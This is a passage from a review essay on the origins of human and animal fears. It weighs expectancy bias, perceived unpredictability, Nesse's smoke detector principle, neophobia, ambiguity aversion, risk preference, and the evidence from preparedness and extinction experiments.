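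The overestimate may come from how the shock itself feels. Volunteers rated the same shock as more painful after a picture of an animal they feared. Among spider phobics, de Jong's group found that the skin response to shocks that followed spider pictures predicted the later overestimate, while the response to the pictures did not. Wiemer suggests that a shock after a spider feels worse and so is easier to remember. These findings are correlations, and pain ratings may partly reflect what volunteers think the experimenter wants to hear.

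Modern threats are harder for Davey to explain. In 1995 Tomarken, Steven Sutton and Mineka compared snakes with damaged electrical outlets. People judged that shocks belonged more with outlets than with snakes, yet they overestimated how often shocks had followed snakes and not how often shocks had followed outlets. If knowledge of what causes what drove the bias, it should have been much stronger for outlets. Tomarken and colleagues proposed that the bias depends on emotional similarity, since people rated the emotions provoked by snakes and shocks as more alike than those provoked by outlets and shocks.

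Several other experiments found that people initially expected shocks after both ancestral and modern threats but continued to overestimate them only for the ancestral ones. Davey and Dixon, however, found that the overestimation persisted for both kinds of threat. Wiemer attributes the disagreement to differences in how researchers defined fear and matched their pictures. Davey's explanation was that people in Western cultures fear ancestral threats more, which would produce a stronger bias. That may be so, but it uses existing fears to explain the bias, when he had set out to explain why those fears are unevenly distributed.

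Edelmann (1995), in *Innateness versus expectation in human fears*, asked Davey whether a biased expectation starts a fear or only keeps it going. The evidence from patients fits the second role better. de Jong and Peters (2007), in *Blood injection injury fears*, describe covariation bias as one of the things thought to make phobias persist. In two studies of people with phobias, only the untreated participants showed the bias, although an earlier study found it equally in treated and untreated people and in healthy volunteers. Among 13 spider phobics, the bias that remained after treatment predicted how much fear had returned two years later. None of these findings shows that the bias was there before the phobia.

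Expectation also has less influence on what people notice than the account might suggest. *Expectancies Influence Attention to Neutral But Not Necessarily to Threatening Stimuli* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which volunteers were given a hint about whether to expect a bird or a spider, then looked for one in a grid of nine pictures. Expecting a spider made them considerably slower to find a bird, but the hints made no difference to how fast they found spiders. This fits better with a system that picks out spiders regardless of expectation, though the volunteers were adults with a lifetime's knowledge of spiders.

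### Unpredictable and uncontrollable animals

Jason Armfield (2007), in *Understanding animal fears*, tried to identify what makes an animal frightening to people. His Cognitive Vulnerability Model holds that people fear whatever they perceive as dangerous, disgusting, unpredictable and uncontrollable, and that experience affects fear only by changing those perceptions.

Armfield gave questionnaires to 162 first-year university students in Adelaide. Each student rated four animals from a set of eight, using scales from 1 to 7. Snakes had the highest average fear, at 4.47, followed by spiders at 4.00, rats at 3.44 and cockroaches at 3.00. Ducks, guinea pigs, cats and rabbits all averaged below 2. He then compared the animals' average fear ratings with their averages for each perception. Unpredictability accounted for 98% of the variation in fear between animals and uncontrollability for 94%,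 compared with 87% for danger and 48% for disgust. Familiarity accounted for 24%, which was not statistically significant. Spiders, for instance, were more familiar to the students than rabbits.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a line through only eight points, one for each animal, and Armfield had chosen four animals that people commonly fear and four that they don't. Many qualities that separate snakes and rats from rabbits and guinea pigs would fit such a line well. The four feared animals did rank in the same order for unpredictability as for fear. But when Armfield compared students who had rated the same animal, unpredictability explained far less of the variation in fear: about a third for rats, a sixth for spiders and a fiftieth for guinea pigs.

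Uncontrollability did much better on that comparison, explaining roughly 70% of the variation for each of the feared animals. But the uncontrollability score is, to a considerable extent, a measure of the fear it is supposed to explain. One of its three questions asked whether the student would lose control, for example by panicking or freezing, if the animal came toward them as fast as it could. Someone who says yes is reporting fear. The other two asked whether they could deal with the animal and would feel in control of the encounter, and a frightened person would probably say no to both.

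This objection doesn't apply to unpredictability, because the questions about it concern whether a person can guess how the animal will move. Fear could still come first and make an animal's movements seem erratic. Experiments can settle this, and Armfield cites two of his own in which changing how unpredictable, uncontrollable and dangerous a spider seemed changed how much people said they feared it. So these perceptions can probably cause fear, at least as people report it.

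That leaves the question of where the perceptions come from. *The generalized expectancy bias* (1995), a commentary on Davey, objects that expectations don't explain the pattern of fears because they are themselves products of a person's surroundings. The same objection applies to perceptions. Armfield asked the students about the worst harm each animal had done to them, harm to others that they had seen or heard of, and fear shown by their parents and others. Of 48 correlations between such experiences and fear, only one was significant. He concluded that fear doesn't come directly from bad experiences. But if everyone in Adelaide has heard the same warnings about snakes, those warnings could raise the average fear without explaining why one student fears snakes more than another.

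Evolution could also supply the perceptions. Edelmann suggested that people may learn to fear certain core features instead of particular objects, which would still imply something inborn. An animal with an inherited wariness of erratic movement would end up fearing many snakes without inheriting anything about snakes. This would also plausibly explain why few people fear hammers and wall sockets, since a hammer goes where its user swings it and a socket stays in the wall. But movement can't be the whole explanation, because Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear toy snakes that didn't move.

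### People who work with snakes

If fear follows expectation, people who handle snakes every day without much harm should lose their fear of them. *Fear inoculation among snake experts* (Coelho, Polák and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 experts at a Bangkok institute who handled venomous snakes to extract venom or show them to visitors, 28 firefighters who removed snakes from houses, and 71 students who had never handled one. On a twelve-question test of snake fear, the experts averaged 0.36, the firefighters 3.15 and the students 4.37. Fifteen students, two firefighters and no experts scored high enough to suggest a phobia.

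The effect of being bitten is more surprising, because a bite pairs a snake with pain about as directly as possible. The 19 people who had been bitten averaged 0.63, against 4.17 for everyone else, and the result was similar for venomous bites alone. Coelho and colleagues explain the low scores through *latent inhibition*, in which harmless encounters with a cue make it harder to learn a fear of it later. They also cite an experiment by Mineka and Cook in which watching other monkeys behave calmly around snakes protected observers from later learning the fear, while mere exposure to snakes did not. The observers had apparently learned something like an expectation of safety.

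But the groups differed in other ways. People who are terrified of snakes don't choose to work with cobras. All but one of the experts and firefighters were men, most of the students were women, and women are more likely to have phobias. The three groups were equally afraid of situations such as enclosed places, so the experts were not fearless in general, but that doesn't show that they were ever afraid of snakes. Bites also don't always have this effect. Among Igbo people in Nigeria, those who met snakes more often feared them less, but those who had been bitten were more likely to kill them. Perhaps a bite worsens the attitude of a farmer who has met few snakes much more than that of someone who has had thousands of harmless encounters. An account based on expectation can accommodate both effects if it counts harmless encounters as well as bites.

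### Why selection might favour a general learner

The expectancy account needs a reason why evolution would leave something as important as danger to learning. The neuroscientist Michael Fanselow argues that genes cannot encode every threat an animal will meet, so natural selection favoured a system that learns very fast from whatever comes before harm. If he is right, fear is learned quickly in general, and the speed with which people come to fear snakes is not evidence of a special mechanism for snakes.

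Laboratory results fit this reasonably well. Ney and colleagues' volunteers had learned about an arbitrary shape after only two shocks. In most experiments that compare snakes or spiders with flowers or mushrooms, people acquire the response to both at a similar rate, and any difference appears later, as the response fades. However, learning may be so quick with both kinds of picture that a small advantage for snakes would not show. Also, even if genes cannot encode every threat, they could still encode a few. A species could then learn quickly about threats in general, with a head start on snakes, which is roughly what Ohman and Mineka believe.

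To show such a head start, researchers must meet Vincent LoLordo's three requirements for a selective association, which he restated with Droungas in 1989. The two applied them to the best human evidence available, an experiment that Ohman's group had published in 1978. For some volunteers, snakes and spiders, or flowers and mushrooms, signaled a shock. For others, they signaled that a reaction-time task was coming. Responses to the snakes and spiders lasted longer after shocks, and responses to the flowers and mushrooms lasted longer after the task.

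LoLordo and Droungas doubted that the task had taught the volunteers anything, because they showed little sign of learning during it. Ohman and Mineka answered that eight trials may have been too few for the learning to show at the time, and that something must have caused the later difference. Both points are reasonable, but a longer experiment would have been better evidence than either.

Even a result that fully met LoLordo and Droungas's standard, however, would not rule out Davey's account, because expectations are selective too. A person who believes that snakes bite will expect pain after a picture of a snake but has no reason to expect a reaction-time task. Such a result would rule out the explanation that snakes are merely more noticeable, but not the explanation that people have heard about them.

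That is why the evolutionary side relies heavily on studies of monkeys that had never seen a snake. Mineka and Cook, replying to Davey in *Expectancy bias as sole or partial account of selective associations?* (1995), found his criticisms of the primate studies unconvincing. Their reply is strong if expectation means beliefs learned during life, because the monkeys had none about snakes.

The reply is less convincing for people, whose fear of snakes could come mostly from parents, films and folklore even if rhesus monkeys inherit a small bias. The bias might also work through expectation. A monkey could be born inclined to expect trouble from a snake-like shape once a companion panics. Evolution would then explain why the bias exists, and expectancy would describe how it works. Mineka and Cook made much the same point when they said that the two hypotheses largely concern different levels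 of cause, and they allowed that expectancies might sometimes be the immediate mechanism.

Davey's account then becomes somewhat less distinct from preparedness. *What is the critical evidence favoring expectancy bias theory* (1995), another commentary on his paper, argues that he never said what evidence would support his theory and refute preparedness. The two theories do make different predictions about modern hazards. If people expect equal harm from a gun and a snake, and are equally afraid of both beforehand, Davey's theory gives no reason to predict that they will learn more readily about the snake, whereas a narrow evolved bias should still make them do so.

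## The case for general caution toward anything unfamiliar

A readiness to fear snakes helps only against dangers like those a species' ancestors faced, and Davey's expectancy bias works only if a person already has some opinion about the hazard. Neither helps much against a newly arrived predator or an untried berry, but a broad wariness of unfamiliar things would help with both.

Arguments for general caution often fail to distinguish known risk, unknown probability and novelty. Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, use *risk* when people can calculate the probabilities, as in roulette, and *uncertainty* when they can't. *Ambiguity* is a kind of uncertainty in which information about the odds is vague, as when someone knows only that the chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. Novelty depends on what an individual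 has met before. Szabo and Ringler (2022), in *Fear of the new?*, use *neophobia* for wariness of anything an animal has never encountered, not only new flavours.

Evidence that people dislike bad or vague odds does not by itself show that they are wary of new things. A commuter who crosses the same icy bridge every winter knows the bridge well but not the odds of slipping, while a tourist trying a new casino game may know the exact odds from a printed card. People's reactions to a new technology are hard to interpret because it can combine novelty with odds that are both bad and vague.

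### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse has made an influential argument that evolution should produce a lot of unnecessary fear. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast because one that missed a fire would be much worse. Nesse applies this reasoning to pain, vomiting, coughing and panic, which usually do much less harm than they prevent.

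Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Let p(H) be the probability that the lion is there, CH the cost of an attack if the animal does nothing, and CD the cost of the defence, which here is running away. Assume that running gives complete protection. If the animal runs, it pays CD whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it pays CH when there is a lion and nothing when there isn't, which averages out at p(H) × CH. It should therefore run whenever

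p(H) × CH > CD

or, dividing both sides by CH, whenever p(H) > CD/CH.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that uses 100 calories to run away and would lose 10,000 in a lion attack. The animal should run whenever there is more than a 1% chance of a lion. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms, but the animal is still doing the best it can with the information it has. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not believe his calculations at first.

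The 99% applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. To work it out, Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, used *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions based on unreliable cues. Dangerous animals make louder noises on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the animal has to pick a loudness above which it runs. The overall share then depends on the costs, on how often noises come from a real danger, and on how far apart the two averages are, measured in standard deviations:

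| Cost of harm ÷ cost of defence | Noises that come from a real danger | Distance between the averages | Responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 65% |

The cut-off in the first row is slightly lower than Nesse's rule implies, and correcting it gives about 35%. The difference matters little because all these numbers are illustrative. Nesse could find no measurements of how much real danger signals and harmless noises overlap. The table still shows that false alarms can stay common even when an animal's senses are good, provided that danger is rare and very harmful.

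Nesse's rule explains why a healthy person might have a panic attack in a supermarket, but not what sets off the alarm, because it takes the probability of harm, p(H), as given. An animal with an inherited readiness to fear snakes assigns a high p(H) to anything long and wavy, while a neophobic animal assigns one to anything it doesn't recognise. Both can follow the rule perfectly and will still have many false alarms. Frequent needless fear is therefore no evidence for general caution over narrow evolved fears.

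Nesse himself thinks the various kinds of anxiety fall between separate systems and a single one. He accepts that animals learn to fear snakes and spiders faster than other things, and he thinks natural selection has "partially differentiated" particular defences from more general ancestors.

He also describes how experience changes the threshold. Harmless encounters with a cue raise it, as in extinction, while an attack should lower it, because an attack suggests that predators are common. General caution relies on this adjustment, since an animal that stayed wary of everything it had once found strange would have very little to eat.

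### Wariness of new foods, objects and places

Rats are the standard example of neophobia. Like other omnivores, they can eat many things, some of them poisonous. *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment* describes how a rat responds to an unfamiliar food. It may avoid the food at first, sometimes for days. Then it stretches its neck toward the food, sniffs it, touches it with its whiskers, eats a little and moves away. If the food does it no harm, the rat eats more later.

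Neophobia and the taste learning that Garcia discovered work together. Because the rat eats only a little of a new food, it can survive a poison and learn from it. Nesse's formula covers a single choice between reacting and not reacting, so it leaves out the less risky option of testing the food. An animal that fled from all new food would be safe from poison but would never discover anything good to eat.

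*A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of species. It timed how long 1,439 birds from 136 species took to touch their usual food, once with an unfamiliar object beside it and once without. The object made birds slower overall, and individuals were fairly consistent when tested again about two weeks later. *Repeatability*, the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals, was 0.52 with the object and 0.43 without it, so part of the consistency came from some birds being slow to eat in general. For the difference between the two times, repeatability was only 0.27 after taking ecology into account.

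Differences between species fit the idea that wariness depends on costs and benefits. Migratory species took about 136 seconds longer than non-migratory ones to overcome the effect of the object, with a plausible range of 6 to 275 seconds. Migrants pass through many places without time to learn what is dangerous there, so caution should be worth more to them. The extra delay also shrank by about 62 seconds for each additional type of food in a species' diet. A bird that eats only one kind of food loses little by ignoring new ones. It's also possible that wariness came first and led some species to specialise by keeping them from trying new foods, which is one of the hypotheses that Miller and colleagues tested.

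Unfamiliar things can also attract animals. *Spontaneous object recognition*, a review of research on memory, cites an experiment in which a hungry rat spent considerable time investigating a new feature of its surroundings before eating. In another, thirsty rats explored a new blind alley before drinking. These experiments show that novelty doesn't automatically produce avoidance, though caged animals risk less by exploring than wild ones do, and domestication may have made these rats bolder.

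### One kind of wariness or several

If a single tendency explains an animal's caution about new foods, objects and places, the individuals most wary of one should also be most wary of the others. *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* (Dusang, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 26 wild-caught house sparrows. An earlier experiment had found no connection, but it gave the birds no reason to enter the new place, so it may have measured curiosity instead of fear. This time the researchers kept the sparrows without food overnight, then put a familiar food dish in an adjoining cage that the birds had never entered. In a separate week, they put an unfamiliar object, such as a plastic egg or a drink umbrella, on or around the dish in the home cage.

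The sparrows took significantly longer to eat in both situations, and each bird was fairly consistent within each test. Yet a bird's wariness in the new cage did not significantly predict its wariness of new objects. Dusang and colleagues concluded that the tests measure distinct traits, but acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect a link. The small sample matters because all six correlations between delays in the two tests were positive, from 0.17 to 0.33, and with 26 birds a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. The experiment therefore rules out a strong link but not a modest one. Some earlier studies of other species found a connection, and others did not.

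Caution toward new food seems to be the most separate from other kinds of caution. *Artificially Increased Yolk Hormone Levels and Neophobia in Domestic Chicks* reports almost no correlation (0.03 to 0.1) between how long chicks hesitated near a new object and how long they hesitated over food with a new smell or unfamiliar grains. Chicks from eggs with extra hormones were quicker to eat beside a new object but gave more distress calls in an unfamiliar enclosure. This is hard to reconcile with a single underlying level of caution, though distress calls may partly reflect being alone. In *Use of a food neophobia test to characterize personality traits*, dairy calves that were bold toward a new object were also bold toward an unfamiliar person, but their response to new food did not predict this boldness.

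Domestication also supports the case for general caution, though less clearly. *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet* reports that laboratory rats are less neophobic than wild rats, but that a later study could not replicate early claims that they are less wary of new food than wild rats are.

These correlations show whether the same individuals are the cautious ones in every situation, not whether animals are generally cautious. Suppose every sparrow hesitates at new objects and new places, but separate genes and experiences determine how long it hesitates at each. The correlations would be near zero even though every sparrow was cautious about both. Dusang and colleagues' results fit this description, because on average the birds slowed down for every new object and both new cages. So the evidence favours a broad trigger whose strength varies separately for different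 kinds of novelty.

Nesse's formula could explain the separation. Poison, a predator and an unfamiliar place cause different amounts of harm, and an animal gives up different amounts by avoiding each. A rat can reduce the danger of new food by eating a little, but it can't limit the harm from a cat in the same way. We would therefore expect natural selection to have set the thresholds independently.

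### Unknown odds

Ambiguity is easier to study in people than novelty is, because an experimenter can hide the odds while keeping everything else familiar. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person wins a prize by drawing a ball of a given colour. Many people prefer the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black.

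No single belief about the second urn makes both choices sensible. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the second is below one half. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to one. Such a person seems to dislike not knowing the odds, in addition to any dislike of losing. Economists call this preference for known over unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

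If caution toward the unfamiliar is general, people who dislike ambiguity in one kind of choice should also dislike it in others, and some recent evidence suggests they do. *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes* compared choices about money with choices about medical treatment. People more averse to ambiguity about money were also more averse to it about medicine, with a slope of 0.76 among those tested in person but only 0.37 among those tested online. *Ambiguity preferences in intertemporal and risky choice* compared choices with vague odds and choices with vague delays, and found a correlation of 0.28 between how much ambiguity mattered in each. Both results suggest a shared tendency, but much of each person's response is specific to the kind of choice.

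People avoid ambiguity less consistently than the urn experiments suggest. Zhu and colleagues, citing work by Martin Kocher's group, note that people tend to avoid ambiguity when they stand to gain but often seek it when they stand to lose. This may be because a vague chance of loss could turn out to be small. People also often prefer the ambiguous option when a gain is unlikely, presumably because the unknown chance could be better than a known 5%. Even with ordinary lotteries, participants in *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty* were averse to risk but, on average, willing to pay slightly more when less was known about the odds.

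The results for losses matter most here, because a danger is a possible loss. If people avoid vague odds mainly when they might win something, ambiguity aversion is a poor model for fear of an unknown animal. But an attack by a lion behind a bush is an unlikely and terrible loss, and people's choices in bets for modest sums may be a poor guide to how they react to that.

Attitudes to ambiguity are also hard to measure. Zhu and colleagues used several tasks. One found the precise chance of winning $100 that a volunteer considered as good as a vague chance, and another found the guaranteed sum the volunteer would accept instead of the vague chance. Among 171 people choosing between possible gains, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.08. Scores on the first task were also unrelated to willingness to take known risks (a correlation of −0.01), which suggests that dislike of ambiguity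 and dislike of risk are distinct.

Unreliable measures make real connections look weaker, though. In a second experiment, 268 people repeated the tasks at least nine days later, and their first and second scores correlated at 0.56 for the guaranteed sum but only 0.20 for the precise chance. The standard correction divides the observed correlation between the two tasks, 0.17 at the first session, by the square root of 0.56 × 0.20. This gives about 0.5, a moderately strong link. Statisticians advise against trusting the correction when measures are this unreliable, so the experiments leave open whether people have a stable attitude to ambiguity that the tasks measure badly.

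### General and domain-specific risk-taking

Psychologists know more about people's attitudes to known risks. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about how willing people were to take risks, some were counts of risky activities such as smoking or gambling, and the rest were laboratory tasks, most with real money at stake.

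Frey and colleagues then looked for a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that many measures share, like the general factor in intelligence tests. In their model, each score could depend on the general factor, a narrower factor, and influences specific to that measure. They found a general factor, which they called R, and it was very stable. Among 109 people retested after six months, the two R scores had a correlation of 0.85.

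R is stable but leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. The whole model accounted for 31% of that variation. R made up 61% of this share, or about 19% of the total, and seven narrower factors covering health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and lotteries made up the rest. R also explained almost nothing about the laboratory tasks, whose results correlated only weakly with one another and with people's descriptions of themselves. The tasks may be poor measures. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which drew on 358 measures, likewise found that people's scores on laboratory tasks were much less stable over time than their descriptions of themselves.

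The narrower factors fit earlier work by Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz, who published a questionnaire in 2002 that asked separately about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. They found that few people were consistently cautious or bold across all five. Someone who enjoys rock climbing may be unwilling to gamble, and they traced such differences mostly to how much danger and benefit people saw in each activity. Frey's group included this questionnaire among its 39 measures. The group's results support both sides to some extent, since people do have an overall inclination toward or away from risk, but it leaves most of their behaviour unexplained.

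That inclination may also come from something other than caution. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people about their general attitude to risk, their personalities and how often they did risky things. General risk preference predicted risky behaviour on its own, but not once the researchers accounted for other traits. Impulsivity was the best predictor, followed by sensation seeking (a taste for new and intense experiences), willingness to take health risks, willingness to take social risks, and being male. R could still be real, since it probably includes some sensation seeking and impulsivity, which Frey's measures already had scales for.

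*Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity*, a 2026 paper, reports that sensation seekers avoided uncertain stimulation less than other people, while impulsive people avoided it more. Someone can therefore take many risks and still dislike not knowing what will happen, so a general factor in risk-taking is only weak support for a general fear of the unfamiliar. Most of the risks Frey and colleagues asked about, such as smoking, are also familiar to the people who take them.

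### Animals that do not flee

Animals that meet a new predator offer a more direct test. Charles Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos so tame in 1835 that he could push a hawk off its branch with the muzzle of his gun. In his account of the voyage of the *Beagle*, he argued that birds' fear of people is a particular instinct that develops over generations, rather than a result of general caution about danger. His best evidence was from the Falkland Islands, where geese nested on islets, apparently to escape foxes, but showed little of the same wariness toward humans.

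Introduced predators have killed off many island species since then. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. This is weaker evidence than Darwin's, because the snake hunts at night and the birds may not have noticed it in time to react. An animal must also recognise something as unfamiliar before it can be wary of it, so a new predator that resembles a harmless local species might not seem new.

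The tameness of the Galápagos birds is compatible with Nesse's principle. Where predators are rare, an unfamiliar animal is less likely to be dangerous, but fleeing still takes time and energy. Selection would then favour less caution, and the descendants of wary birds could become tame. If so, general wariness exists but can weaken through evolution, leaving island animals badly prepared when conditions change. The tameness of the Falkland geese is harder to explain this way because foxes lived on the islands with them.

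Caution is also worthwhile only if the animal's reaction works. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse gave a version of his rule for defences that protect only partially. It compares what the animal loses by defending itself with how much the defence reduces the expected harm, instead of with the whole harm. Brilot (2012) discusses a bird that becomes more vigilant because of sparrowhawks. The same vigilance might protect it equally well from a merlin, another bird of prey, but do nothing against a cat. A general alarm is therefore most useful when one reaction, such as keeping a distance, helps against many dangers.

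On this evidence, unfamiliarity alone makes many animals hesitate over food, objects and places. The strength of this caution varies separately for each, and it can be too weak to save them from a new predator. There is little evidence that the same people are cautious about bad odds, vague odds and new things, partly because most studies measure only one or two of the three.

This kind of caution is also a doubtful explanation for phobias, since it normally fades with harmless contact. Nesse answers that people with snake phobias in cities almost never see a snake, and that a few sessions of gradual exposure usually reduce the fear. This explains why the fear lasts, but not why Cook and Mineka's monkeys learned to fear toy snakes and not flowers, when both were equally new to them.

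## Does a learned fear of snakes last longer?

If people feared snakes only because snakes are unfamiliar, the fear should fade after enough harmless encounters. Seligman predicted that a prepared fear would fade much more slowly, and this became the main test of his theory in people. He also predicted that prepared fears would form faster, but volunteers learn so quickly from any picture that an advantage for snakes is hard to detect. Extinction, the fading of a learned fear, takes longer, so a difference is more likely to show. It is also closer to the problem people with phobias face, a fear that does not go away.

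Ohman and Mineka argue that learning researchers have no reason to treat any one feature of a learned response, whether speed, size or persistence, as the best sign of learning. That is fair, but if an effect on any of the three measures counts as support for a theory, the theory has three chances to be supported by luck.

### Ohman's experiments

In early work by Arne Ohman's group, pictures of snakes and similar things sometimes produced larger skin responses than neutral pictures before anyone had received a shock, and the threat of a shock widened the gap. So a volunteer who sweats at a picture of a snake after a shock may only be on edge, without having learned anything about the snake. The group had to solve this problem before it could test the prediction.

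In 1975, Ohman and two co-workers dealt with this by adding comparison groups. They showed 120 volunteers pictures of either snakes or houses, for eight seconds at a time. Some volunteers received a shock as the picture ended, others received shocks that did not coincide with the pictures, and a third set received none. Everyone then saw the picture ten more times without a shock. Volunteers who had received shocks paired with snakes still responded more strongly to the picture than their comparison groups did, but those who had received shocks paired with houses did not. One shock was enough to produce this effect with snakes, but five were not enough with houses. Only the volunteers who had received shocks paired with snakes rated their picture as more frightening afterwards. The researchers also measured blood flow in the finger and found no such difference.

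A year later, Ohman, Fredrikson, Hugdahl and Rimmo reported a simpler design in *The premise of equipotentiality in human classical conditioning* (1976). Each volunteer saw two pictures of the same type, and a shock followed only one of them, so the response to the other measured general nervousness. One group saw snakes and spiders, another flowers and mushrooms, and a third circles and triangles.

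The snake and flower groups learned equally fast. After the shocks stopped, the difference in response to the two pictures lasted longer for snakes and spiders than for flowers and mushrooms, with shapes in between. If evolution had made only snakes and spiders special, the difference should have lasted about as long for flowers as for shapes. Part of the gap between snakes and flowers may exist because flowers are unusually hard to connect with a shock, perhaps because people find them pleasant. Many later experiments used flowers and mushrooms as the comparison, which would make snakes look more special than they are.

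In another 1976 experiment, with 40 people, the picture signalled either a shock or a tone that the volunteer had to react to quickly. Responses to snakes and spiders lasted longer only when the picture had signalled a shock. LoLordo and Droungas's doubts about the similar experiment of 1978 apply here too.

Changes in heart rate give some reason to think that the volunteers were learning fear and not only paying attention. In 1986, E. W. Cook, Hodes and Lang reported that, after training, people's hearts sped up when they saw a picture of a snake or spider that signalled a shock or a loud noise, but slowed when a neutral picture signalled the same thing. Ohman and Mineka think people had learned two different responses, one of them defensive.

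By the 1980s, the extinction result had a reputation for being hard to replicate. Ohman and Mineka thought most of the failures unconvincing. In one, published in 1987, volunteers had barely learned to respond to any of the pictures, so there was little learning to fade. Another experiment did not include anything unpleasant. These are good reasons to discount a failure, but researchers tend to look harder for faults in experiments that contradict their views, and Ohman and Mineka do not report examining the successful experiments as closely.

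### Counting successes and failures

In 2018, Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on conditioning with pictures of snakes and spiders, covering 32 experiments and 1,887 participants. Skin responses to snakes and spiders resisted extinction more than responses to neutral pictures in 10 of the 32 experiments. Åhs and colleagues concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias. They suspected that the early positive results from Öhman's group were partly due to *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers to leave negative ones unpublished.

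In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, Del Giudice objected to the review's method of counting how many experiments reached statistical significance, because it ignores their *power*, the chance that an experiment of a given size will detect a real effect. Suppose that people do hold on to a fear of snakes for longer, but each experiment has only a one-in-three chance of detecting this. About two thirds of the experiments will then fail to detect it, which is close to what Åhs and colleagues found. Low power is likely here because the experiments test whether the gap between responses to the picture paired with a shock and the safe picture is wider for snakes than for flowers, and that usually takes more people than detecting the gap itself.

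The usual remedy is to pool the data, but the papers had not reported the necessary averages and the raw data no longer existed. Del Giudice instead used the test statistics the papers did report. The 32 experiments had produced 27 tests, because one paper analysed six experiments together. He dropped one test because its researchers had never run the relevant comparison. He also changed one failure, from a 1991 experiment, to a success. Volunteers in that experiment received a single reminder shock and then saw the pictures 92 times without a shock. Åhs and colleagues had counted it as a failure because snakes and spiders showed no advantage before the reminder, but Del Giudice argued that the 92 showings were the real test of extinction. His corrected count was 11 successes in 26 tests, or 42%.

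He then examined the p-values of the 11 successes. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and results are conventionally called significant when it is below .05. Six of the 11 p-values were below .01. If there were no effect and only results that were significant by chance had been published, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and .05, with about two below .01. Only two of the 11 were just under .05, where p-values tend to fall when researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it works. Del Giudice concluded that selective reporting could not be the whole explanation.

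This is good evidence of a real effect in at least some of the experiments, but eight of the 11 successes came from work by Ohman and his collaborators between 1975 and 1981. Other researchers ran 18 of the 26 tests and had only three successes, when chance alone would have produced about one.

### The size of the effect

Del Giudice measured the size of the effect with *partial eta squared*. This is the share of the variation in people's responses that is associated with the effect, after excluding variation that other factors in the analysis explain. His estimate was .035, or 3.5%, across all the studies, and .012 without those from Ohman's group.

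A value of .012 is small. Each person's score is the difference between their response to the picture that used to come with a shock and their response to the safe one. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the average person in the snake group would score higher than about 59% of the flower group, compared with 50% if there were no effect and about 65% at a value of .035.

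Del Giudice thought the drop from .035 to .012 fitted the idea that selective reporting had inflated the early results. Ohman and Mineka's complaint about failed replications suggests another explanation, that Ohman's laboratory was better at producing conditioning. But .012 could also be too high. Twelve of the 15 unsuccessful tests had no usable statistics, so Del Giudice assumed that their effects matched the average of the other three. If many of the 12 had found no difference, or a slight one in the wrong direction, the true effect would be smaller still.

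Del Giudice calculated that a study of 54 people, the median size, has a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect of .012, depending on how strongly people's responses to the two pictures are correlated. These figures are probably too high, because the published test statistics from which he derived .012 already reflect that correlation, and his calculation appears to allow for it a second time. Allowing for it once gives a chance of only about 12%. To have an 80% chance, a study would need about 650 people, rather than the 100 to 230 he gives. The other laboratories succeeded in three of their 18 tests, which fits the lower figure better, since a chance of 27% to 54% should have produced between five and ten successes.

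Del Giudice called for one or more large *preregistered* studies, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. None seems to have appeared since. An experiment that gives electric shocks to several hundred people is expensive, and a result that small may not seem worth the trouble.

### Telling people that the shocks are over

Psychologists use *instructed extinction* to test Seligman's claim that reasoning does little against a prepared fear. After the learning phase, the experimenter tells the volunteer that there will be no more shocks, and often removes the electrode. A comparison group has a similar conversation that doesn't mention the shocks. Luck and Lipp (2016), in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning*, trace the method to 1937. In 1938, Mowrer reported that he could switch the skin response on and off by reattaching and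 removing the electrode.

With neutral cues, telling people that no more shocks will come usually weakens the learned response at once or makes it fade faster. Luck and Lipp found two possible exceptions. People still rate a picture that came with a shock as more unpleasant than the safe one, even after their skin response to it has gone. The skin response also survived the instruction in experiments that used a shock so painful that a tenth of the volunteers refused to go on. A learned fear may therefore persist after this instruction even without a prepared cue, if the experience was bad enough.

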